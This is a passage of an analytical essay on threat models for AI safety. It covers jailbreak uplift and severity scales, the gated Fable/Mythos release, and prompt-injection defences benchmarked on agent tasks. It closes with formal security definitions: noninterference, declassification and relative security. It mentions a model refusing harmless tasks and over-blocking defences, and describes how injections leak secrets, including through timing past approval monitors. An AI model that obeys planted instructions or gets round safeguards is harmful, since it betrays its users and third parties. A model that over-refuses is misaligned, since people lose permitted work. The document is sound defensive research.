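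Limiting the total information an attacker gains is much harder than having a judge grade each answer. The developer doesn't know what the attacker believed beforehand, so it can't tell how much the answers added. The attacker can also spread questions across several accounts or companies, so that no developer sees all the answers together. The amount of information, in bits, doesn't measure harm, since the last missing detail may matter more than everything before it. Students may ask the same questions for good reasons, and a limit strict enough to stop a patient attacker would restrict them too.

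Measuring what the attacker learns works for dangerous knowledge, but harassment and disinformation need a different test. Someone who gets a model to write an abusive message may learn no new facts but can still harm someone by sending it.

### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The same answer about a software flaw could therefore result from a jailbreak when a Fable user gets it but be normal service for an approved Mythos customer.

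Companies have a good reason to make this distinction, because security professionals do much of the same work as attackers. Anthropic's account of the safeguards on Fable 5, an earlier version, divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the safeguards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
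| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A model can't establish either from the request, just as Alice's assistant couldn't confirm a refund approval from Bob's email. Verification moves the check outside the conversation, so the threat model then has to cover stolen accounts and dishonest employees at approved organisations.

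What counts as a harmful answer also changes when a company changes its policy. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce wrongful refusals, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Some answers that would have required a jailbreak in July presumably no longer did in September. Souly and colleagues had warned that changes in providers' terms could make their questions outdated.

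In June 2026, a disagreement over what counted as harmful led to two models being taken offline. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users.

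Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The Amazon researchers got past a safeguard, so this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but according to Anthropic's evidence it gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but its comparison is the right kind of evidence, and others with access to the report could repeat it. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

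### Naming the actor, the harm and the uplift

A developer can make a more testable claim than "our model gives no harmful answers". It can name the people it wants to stop, what they would be trying to do, and how much help would be too much. For an actor A with a harmful goal g, the help, or uplift, is

U(A, g) = P(A achieves g with the system) − P(A achieves g with other available tools).

The developer then claims that U stays below some limit, given the actor's skills, money, time and number of attempts. The actor might be someone with $1,000, a month to spend and no laboratory training. Rude answers and textbook facts would not count against this claim. An answer that only a state laboratory could use wouldn't either, so the developer has to say openly that the claim doesn't cover states.

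Both probabilities are hard to estimate for catastrophes, and nobody will run the real experiment, so testers have to use substitute tasks that experts can grade. The quality of those tasks limits how reliable the claim can be.

Anthropic's draft scale is a partial version of this approach for cybersecurity. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of the ratings determines a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it.

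Because the ratings are added, a famous, easy jailbreak that offers slightly more than existing tools could rate as high as an obscure one that offers much more. Reviewers can correct this only by raising the obscure jailbreak's rating.

Anthropic is most concerned about *universal jailbreaks*. It distinguishes three kinds:

- A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the safeguards block as a precaution.
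- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because a serious attack usually takes several steps. If a technique has an independent 50% chance of working on each of five steps, it gets the attacker through all five only about 3% of the time, whereas a universal jailbreak would work on every step.

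Anthropic reports that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This is useful evidence, but what it shows depends on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. Two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a technique that unlocked seven of ten harmful tasks qualifies. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been working on a standard definition with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A testable definition would fix the list of tasks in advance and state how many of them one technique must unlock.

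The industry may be moving towards a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November. The system is based on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

Outside testers also name the harm they are testing for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives separate results for chemical and biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it estimates that one attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates the cost to an attacker of jailbreaking a model reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and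 Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

The cost of a jailbreak is easier to use in a threat model than a success rate, because a developer can compare it with what the named actor could afford. But neither measures uplift by itself. A single failure of a very capable model could matter more than weak safeguards on a model that has little dangerous help to give.

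### Whether jailbreaks are the simpler problem

Some researchers think jailbreaks are the easier problem because certain outputs should never appear. Judging an email from Alice's assistant requires knowing what she asked for and who may receive the email, but we can decide without such facts that a public chatbot should not give out instructions for a nerve agent.

The best argument for this view is that a developer can block a larger set that contains H, and accept some wrongful refusals, without knowing exactly where H ends. Anthropic does this with what it calls a safety margin, which lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some researchers also try to detect patterns inside a model that precede harmful output, which might work however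 the attacker phrased the request.

Rando and colleagues object that attackers can rephrase a request or split it up. They also point out that detectors that monitored the internals of image classifiers failed against newer attacks, and that researchers have already bypassed some similar methods for language models.

The argument also covers fewer outputs than it first appears to. Defenders regularly use even some of the techniques in Anthropic's prohibited class, such as those for avoiding detection. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders, which is a judgement about harms and benefits that could change. Almost no one using a public chatbot has a legitimate need for answers about nerve agents, so a developer can block them broadly and leave the exact boundary undefined. Blocking answers about software flaws just as broadly would take a useful tool away from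 the people who fix them, and a developer who wants to avoid that has to find out who is asking.

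## Which behaviours a defence must preserve

A developer who blocks every answer about software flaws will stop every jailbreak that seeks one. A model that refuses every request would stop all other jailbreaks too, and if the operator removed the tools from Alice's assistant, hostile email could do nothing through it. All of these systems would pass a test that counts only successful attacks. In the earlier notation, a system that never does anything keeps f(t, u′) outside B, the set of breaches, for any edit set, unless B includes failing to do the task.

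*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks, including CaMeL, which keeps an agent's planning apart from outside text. With CaMeL in place, no attack succeeded on any of the twelve models tested, but none of the models completed a task. These results may partly reflect how CaMeL was set up. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark of defences, left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools.

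A threat model therefore also needs to list the tasks the system must still complete and define what counts as completing them. This was easy for an image classifier, which had one job and a labelled test set. Alice's assistant has to handle whatever she asks, including requests nobody anticipated when the operator chose the defence. A tester can only try a sample of these requests, and a defence can score well on that sample while making the assistant much worse at other tasks.

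How the tester scores the sample also matters. Penman trained several defences on the same model with the same data. All scored between 95% and 99% at separating instructions from data, but the share of legitimate probes the model still answered ranged from 15% to 93%. The separation score leaves out legitimate probes that go unanswered, so for the worst defence it covers only about a seventh of the test.

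### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A chat model can learn to refuse harmless requests because of their wording. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that a crude filter might block, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. They added 200 unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. OR-Bench, published by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024, used language models to produce 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are not. It also included toxic prompts, and models that refused more of these generally refused more of the harmless ones.

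Companies now also report how often their safeguards trigger in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, across all users. If security researchers accounted for 4% of sessions, a safeguard could block all of their sessions and the overall rate could still be under 5%. Those researchers would learn much more from a separate figure for each kind of legitimate work.

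Agents also refuse harmless tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They suspect that the model associates AgentDojo's environment with attacks. If so, the rate might be much lower in real use.

The 52 "refused" tasks probably include every task that Fable 5 refused in at least one of the three set-ups the researchers tested. Without CaMeL, the model completed about 67 of the 97 tasks, including about 41 of the 45 that the researchers class as free of refusals, so it must have completed about 26 of the 52. If a refusal always meant failure, the model refused at most 30 tasks, or 31%, without CaMeL.

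### Doing the job during an attack

Li and colleagues report two measures of usefulness alongside the attack success rate. *Benign utility* is the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking. *Utility under attack* is the share of the user's tasks it completes when planted instructions are present. The table gives their results for some of the defences, all running on GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
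|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.80% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.61% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Discards text it flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.15% |
| ProtectAI | Discards text it flags | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.85% |
| Tool Filter | Picks the allowed tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.22% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions as the agent works | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.69% |
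| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.83% |

Prompt Guard 2 seems not to disrupt the agent's work when there is no attack, but when it detects an injection, it discards the tool's whole output, including the information the agent needed. Someone who only wanted to stop Alice's assistant from reading a supplier's page could plant text there that the detector recognises. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences they reviewed protects against attacks on availability, such as trapping an agent in an endless loop.

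Utility under attack is also an incomplete measure, because an agent can finish Alice's task and still carry out the attacker's. Alice wants her task to succeed and the attack to fail in the same run. For undefended GPT-4o, the published averages are consistent with that happening in anywhere from 17.7% (55.5 − 37.8) to 55.5% of runs. A tester with the individual runs can count these cases directly.

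### Instructions the task needs

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to install a program by following the setup file in its repository. Strangers wrote the commands in that file, but the agent must follow them to complete the task. Few benchmarks have included such tasks. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks out of 97 in AgentDojo that require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Paying a bill in a named file, for example, does not require this, because the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. A defence can do well on tasks like this one by keeping to the original plan and ignoring every instruction the agent reads later.

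In every AgentDyn task, the agent encounters at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a bank may ask for a one-time password it has just emailed, or a code repository may report a conflict and explain how to resolve it. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDyn puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly place it, such as in an advertisement on a web page, whereas AgentDojo sometimes puts it in the main text of an innocent person's website.

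Some of the helpful instructions are debatable. In one, a friend's email recommends a discount site where the user can get coupons by entering her shopping account's email address. Many companies train their staff to distrust that kind of message. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask about a one-time password had been failing tasks. An operator who wants agents to ask such questions would score the same behaviour differently.

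AgentDyn mostly uses simple attack templates, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are weak against recent models. With no added defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks and let through 0.9% of the standard attacks, a better combination than any defence achieved on GPT-4o. Attacks adapted to the scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time. AgentDyn therefore provides better evidence about which tasks a defence prevents a model from completing than about which attacks it stops.

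Wang and colleagues call a task *context-dependent* if the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task. They judge that 34 of the 41 defences cannot handle such tasks, although they classify several of those 34 as able to do so with human help. The five benchmarks they examined had no tasks designed to test this, so a defence could look effective by suppressing content that real tasks need.

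The AgentPI benchmark measures the effect with 200 test cases, ten for each combination of five kinds of task and four settings: banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. An agent may have to use a particular tool next, copy an account number from a document, act only if a balance is high enough, find the largest payment in a list, or follow instructions in a source the user named. The attacks target the same steps, for example by supplying a false balance.

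Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON stopped almost all attacks that switched tools or exploited delegated authority. Neither helped much against attacks that altered a value, a condition or a calculation, because the user had allowed that kind of action. Progent also completed fewer than 30% of tasks without an attack, even though the survey lists it among the seven defences that support context-dependent tasks. Defences that only reword or mark up the text kept usefulness near the undefended level but gave little protection.

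Progent took 21% less time than the undefended agent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "early refusal", in which Progent blocks a suspicious step and the work ends there. A customer comparing only speed and blocked tool calls would rate it highly. AgentPI used one small model from 2024 and measured usefulness only without attacks, so its exact rates may not apply to current products, but its method of detecting early refusal should still work for any model.

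### What isolation costs

CaMeL builds on Willison's design, which separates a planning model from a quarantined one. The planning model writes a program of tool calls, and the quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values such as an account number from the outside text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check the values against a security policy before each tool call. A stranger's email can supply a value or affect which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add a step.

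Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers mostly found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's released code and ran all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

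Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested CaMeL without any security policies. They also tested an extended version that keeps outside text from becoming an instruction when one agent passes it to another. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No isolation | CaMeL inside each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
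| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, refusals included | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Isolation reduced task completion much less for the two newer models, which also had less to gain from it on this benchmark. The extended version cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to zero, but GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any isolation. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might get through. A company that isolates GPT-5.5 gives up about a fifth of these tasks for protection against attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

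Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected login check can add a step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. In *AutoDojo*'s analysis of AgentDyn, the user's request fully specifies the work in only 18 of the 60 tasks, and even a fully specified request can run into a login check. In another 30, the request omits a detail, such as an amount or address, for which the planner can leave a blank. In the other 12, it leaves open which action to take, so the planner has to guess.

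Some failures are harder to notice than a refusal. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and instead returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. Because the program had been written before the answer arrived, it could continue without detecting the substitution.

Security policies block further tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the runs without policy checks, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them. A strict policy prevents outside data from determining a payment, but a user who asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file wants the file to determine the payment. TypeGuard, a defence with similar rules, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

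Garby and colleagues recover some of these tasks in their own agent by letting the planner approve particular uses of outside data before it has read any. With one model, this raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Only two of 1,296 runs under attack ended in a breach. Both involved a task that asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If the planner could not approve such uses, the attack would fail, but the agent could not complete the task either. A rule about where data comes from cannot allow the task while blocking the attack, because the original file and the altered one come from the same place.

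Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a harder time, since almost every click depends on what is showing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, wrote plans with fallbacks for likely events such as cookie banners and failed clicks. These plans averaged 213 lines of code, against 52 for AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that an undefended Claude agent could do, the isolated agent succeeded 28% of the time on its first attempt and 57% of the time at least once in five attempts. The second figure is relevant only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt, and even then the failed attempts may have done harm, such as sending wrong emails.

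### A bank and a research assistant

In Li and colleagues' test, ProtectAI and DRIFT let through almost the same share of attacks (0.85% and 0.83%), but ProtectAI completed none of the tasks and DRIFT completed 30%. Any customer whose work resembled the benchmark would choose DRIFT. The choice between two defences depends on the customer only when each preserves tasks that the other does not.

Suppose two defences both let through 1% of attacks. The first plans everything in advance and completes 90% of tasks that the user has fully specified and 10% of those that rely on outside guidance. The second checks each step as it comes and completes 70% and 60% respectively.

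| Workload | Tasks relying on outside guidance | First defence completes | Second defence completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5% | 86% | 69.5% |
| Research assistant | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Benchmark with an even mix | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The first defence is better for the bank, and the second is better for the research assistant. The first is better whenever fewer than about 29% of tasks rely on outside guidance. The second has the better average on the benchmark, so a bank that chose by that average would choose the wrong defence.

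When the attack success rates differ, a customer also has to compare the value of a completed task with the cost of a breach. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks and let through 37.80% of attacks. DRIFT reduced these to 30.0% and 0.83%. Suppose one task in a thousand meets an attack, and ignore the small effect of attacks on task completion. DRIFT is then worth having if

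0.001 × (0.3780 − 0.0083) × L > (0.533 − 0.300) × v,

where L is the loss from a successful attack and v is the value of a completed task. L must be at least about 630 times v. If a task is worth £2, that means a loss of about £1,260, which a bank could easily suffer from one fraudulent payment. A research assistant that reads public papers and has no power to send or delete anything might never lose that much. If attackers became ten times as common, the threshold would fall to about £126.

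The calculation also treats all failures alike. A bank would much rather have an agent that stops and asks than one that pays the wrong supplier, but a completion rate scores both as zero. The bank's threat model should count wrong actions separately from refusals, even when no attacker caused them.

### Who may choose the weights

A benchmark that averages over 60 tasks gives each task a sixtieth of the score, so its designers set weights even if they don't mean to. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies partly because any selection of policies would have been arbitrary. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but an operator who deploys the system has to choose which policies to use.

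Alice's operator is usually in the best position to specify which behaviours a defence must preserve, because it can measure what its customers ask for and how a failed task affects them. Alice is less likely to do this well. Ten of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey rely on people to write policies, grant access or otherwise state what they intend, and the survey leaves open how well users can do this.

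However, the operator doesn't bear all the losses. If the assistant leaks details about Dana, the client, she is harmed by a trade-off that made the product more useful to someone else. The operator should therefore choose only settings that keep the risk to outsiders below an external limit set by the law, a contract or the model's developer. Alice could ask for stricter handling of her own mail within those settings, but she has no right to accept a greater risk on Dana's behalf.

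For jailbreaks, the user can't decide how many harmless requests a defence should refuse to block a dangerous one, because a person seeking a forbidden answer may not care about the harm it does. The developer must decide instead, perhaps within legal limits. A nurse who is refused an answer about overdoses has little say in that decision, and she can't tell from an average over all sessions how often nurses' harmless requests are refused.

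## Formal definitions of a secure agent

A benchmark can show that an attack works, or that every attack the testers tried failed. Only a proof could show that no attack allowed by the threat model works, and a proof needs a mathematical definition of a breach. The definitions in this section mostly concern leaks of private information.

Leaks don't fit the earlier notation well, because there B was a set of outcomes and a tester checked whether one outcome fell inside it. Suppose Alice's assistant tells a stranger that she is busy on Tuesday afternoon. It may have looked in her calendar, or it may say that to everyone. Researchers can't tell which from a single run, so they compare two.

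### Two runs that differ only in a calendar

Dana, the client, emails to ask whether Alice is free at 3 pm on Tuesday. Imagine running the assistant twice on this email, changing nothing except Alice's calendar. In one run she is free, and in the other she is at the dentist. If Dana would receive the same thing in both runs, whatever she wrote and whichever two calendars we compared, then she could learn nothing about the calendar. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this property, *noninterference*, in 1982. Write O(c, a) for everything an outsider sees when Alice's calendar is c and the outsider writes a. Noninterference requires

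O(c₁, a) = O(c₂, a) for every c₁, c₂ and a.

An assistant that is meant to share Alice's availability fails even when nobody attacks it, because it answers "yes" in one run and "no" in the other. To pass, it would have to give Dana the same answer whatever the calendar contained, and then it could not arrange meetings.

The problem is older than language models. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that a login page reveals something about a password even when it rejects a guess, since the person learns the guess was wrong. A payroll database that publishes the average salary also reveals something about each salary.

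### Naming what may be released

*Declassification* weakens noninterference by permitting named releases. In one version, called delimited release, the policy names a function d of the secret, and the two runs need to look the same only when d has the same value in both:

if d(c₁) = d(c₂), then O(c₁, a) = O(c₂, a).

If d(c) is whether calendar c is free at 3 pm on Tuesday, the assistant may answer Dana's question. It must not reveal the dentist appointment, because it must give the same reply for any two calendars that are busy at that time.

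A policy can specify the right information to release and still be too loose. Sabelfeld and Sands classify policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. In their example, a shop may reveal four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. If the attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. Similarly, a policy that let anyone ask about any one hour of Alice's calendar would expose all of it through repeated queries.

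Somebody also has to write the security policy. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, whose developers can list the permissions once because an app does a fixed set of jobs. An agent's job can change with each user request. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a software project, which requires access only to that issue and its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The permissions should change, but the agent has already read text written by strangers, which might influence any new policy it writes. Clearing everything the agent has read would be safe but would also erase useful work.

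*Sapien* (2026) has a model write a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. This model never sees untrusted content, so an outsider can't influence the policy. But the model still has to infer what the user left out. If Alice asks her assistant to "sort out the meeting with Dana", she hasn't specified how much of her calendar the assistant may reveal to Dana. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a noninterference property for agents "with permitted leakage", which also requires someone to decide what to permit.

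### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow systems enforce policies of this kind while an agent runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, only people who may read all of it may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any part was. If Alice, Bob and the supplier may read the contract, but only Alice and Bob may read the cost sheet, an email that draws on both may go only to Alice and Bob.

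FIDES can check two rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if its decision rests entirely on trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. An operator could relax the second rule by letting Alice's data go to other readers as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The relaxed rule would still block an automatic reply to Dana, because her untrusted email would prompt the reply.

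Under the first rule, once an ordinary agent reads one outside email, it can no longer take consequential actions. FIDES therefore borrows Willison's separation of a planning model from a quarantined one, so the planning model doesn't read the email. The software can restrict the quarantined model's answers to yes or no, so the email's author influences at most one bit.

FIDES enforces *explicit secrecy*, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing noninterference would in effect forbid the agent from making any publicly visible call after reading something secret. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

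*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) extends the approach to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict. The software monitors what a command reads, holds back its file changes until it has checked them, and prompts the user to approve unsafe ones. Frequent prompts are a problem because users of Claude Code approve roughly 93% of its permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-type task than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer of those tasks.

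### A reference agent that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a definition, drawn from processor security, that needs no release policy. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early, and attacks such as Spectre exploited the traces this leaves. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) counts a program as secure if running instructions early leaks no more than running them in their normal order. The program's normal behaviour sets the standard, so nobody has to list what it may reveal.

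Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, applies this to agents that plan first and act afterwards:

1. A trusted planner turns Alice's request into a plan, a fixed program of reads, tool calls and branches, before anyone's untrusted text arrives.
2. A trusted interpreter runs the plan. The model does the language work, such as summarising an email.
3. A monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content.
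4. Once untrusted text has reached the model, the model may obey an instruction in it. In the basic version, the agent then makes one call that is not in the plan.

The *reference agent* runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. Its behaviour shows what carrying out the task discloses without an injection.

A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker writes the same text, Alice's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different things. Write A(s, a) for what the attacker sees from the real agent when the secrets are s and the attacker writes a, and R(s, a) for the same with the reference agent. Leaving out some details about how runs start and end, the agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever

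A(s₁, a) ≠ A(s₂, a),

there is some text b for which

R(s₁, b) ≠ R(s₂, b).

In other words, if an attacker can tell two possible secrets apart by writing text a to the agent, they could also have done so by writing some text b, possibly different from a, to an agent that never obeys injections.

### A meeting reply and a reset code

In Dongol's first example of intended disclosure, Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that does not request a meeting but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. The attacker can then tell any two calendars apart. But the reference agent would also have sent the calendar in response to a genuine meeting request, so that request serves as b, and the assistant is relatively secure.

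Suppose the assistant also holds a private reset code left over from another task. The attacker's email asks for the code as well, and the model obeys again, so two runs with different codes produce different messages. The reference agent never sends the code, whatever anyone writes to it, so no b exists and this is a leak.

A tester who counted obeyed injections would record a success for the attacker in both cases. Relative security distinguishes between them, and I expect most users would agree with the result, because Alice had already decided to share her calendar with anyone who asked.

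 The verdict on the meeting reply covers only the one injection in the example, however, and other injections might still leak something.

The definition also permits any leak already in the plan. If the plan sent the supplier's contract to everyone who wrote in, an injection that did the same would disclose nothing more, and the agent would still count as relatively secure. Dongol therefore adds a way to limit what the plan discloses. An engineer proves the limit for the reference agent, where injections play no part, and a theorem extends it to any relatively secure agent.

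This definition still has a weakness, because b may depend on the two secrets. Suppose the assistant tells each sender whether Alice is free at one hour that the sender names, and an injection gets it to send her availability for all 40 hours of the working week. Any two different schedules differ in at least one hour, and a genuine question about that hour would tell them apart. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though the attacker got 40 bits of information and an honest sender would have got one. Dongol describes the same problem with a guessing game and offers a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, in which b may depend on the attacker's text but not on the secrets. The meeting reply passes this version, but the 40-hour injection fails it.

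Removing a tool can also turn a secure agent into an insecure one. Suppose the agent's plan includes sending a report to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same report through a web request. The agent still counts as secure because the reference agent reveals the report anyway. If the operator removes the tool for sending the report, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the same injection now counts as causing a leak.

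### Three axes and an early reply

Every verdict in PlanTERS holds for a stated attacker, which Dongol describes along three axes.

| Axis | What it fixes | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the attacker sees | The contents and order of messages; also their timing; also which requests the monitor refuses or which pages the agent reads |
| Control of the model | Which texts the model treats as instructions, and when it obeys | The attacker chooses both |
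| Injection | What happens when the model obeys | One tool call; a whole program; or a false answer from a model that has no tools |

On the second axis, the model behaves as badly as these limits allow. A proof that covers every choice on this axis doesn't depend on how well a developer trained the model.

The first axis alone can change whether an agent counts as secure. Suppose Alice approves each reply before her assistant sends it. If she approves only the use of the email tool, an injected call can send private data under that approval, and the monitor then blocks her own reply because the approval has been used. If she approves the exact text, an injected message gets through only if it is identical to the reply she approved.

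Suppose the private data is a single word, "yes" or "no", recording whether Alice would accept a lower price. She has approved the reply "yes" to a different question. An injection makes the model try to send the private word just before that reply.

If the private word is "no", the monitor denies the call that would send it, and the planned "yes" goes out at its usual time. If the private word is "yes", it matches the approved text and goes out one step early, and the monitor then blocks the planned reply because the approval has been used. The attacker receives one message containing "yes" in either case. The contents and order of messages therefore reveal nothing, but an attacker who can time them learns Alice's answer. The reference agent always replies at the planned step, so the difference in timing is a leak.

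Dongol proves that approving the exact call is secure against an attacker who doesn't see timing but insecure against one who does. The practical risk depends on the secret. A long document would almost never match the approved reply, so the timing would reveal almost nothing.

Neither definition covers everything a real recipient could notice. The definition for the attacker without timing compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrives between reads. It would miss an injection that sent an extra message only when a secret was 0, even though recipients can count the messages in their inbox. The definition for the attacker with timing compares only runs of the same length, so it can miss leaks that the first definition catches.

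### The fence theorem

A *fence* is a monitor that withdraws tools once the agent has read untrusted content. Dongol's main theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call at the first untrusted read.
- Nothing gives those tools back during the run.
- Each injection the model obeys produces a single tool call.
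- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing can't depend on Alice's secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing.
- The run ends.

For an assistant whose run never ends, such as one that handles email all day, the theorem also requires that the model cannot keep obeying injections forever. A variant gives the model its tools back at the start of each new session, after the software has cleared what the model read in the previous one.

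The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions to follow. After that read, the monitor denies each injected call without any visible effect, while the reference agent waits. Both agents then continue with the same plan and the same monitor state, so the attacker sees the same messages from each.

If the plan reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and only then locks the tool for sending, the model can send the secret before the tool is locked. If the plan locks the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the model can still send anything the agent remembers from earlier sessions. In these examples, the plan is secure only if it locks the tool before the first untrusted read.

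The condition about single calls also matters because an injection that can run a whole program can overwrite a stored value that the plan later sends. The data then leaks in a message that the monitor should allow. The defense works against such programs if the software discards their changes and the monitor also controls what they read.

The fence would be too strict for Alice's original request. She asked her assistant to read the supplier's email and reply with a date, but once the assistant read the email, the fence would withdraw the tool it needs to reply. This doesn't count as a failure under relative security, because the reference agent has the same fence and can't reply either. A monitor that denied every call would also meet the definition, so task completion has to be a separate requirement.

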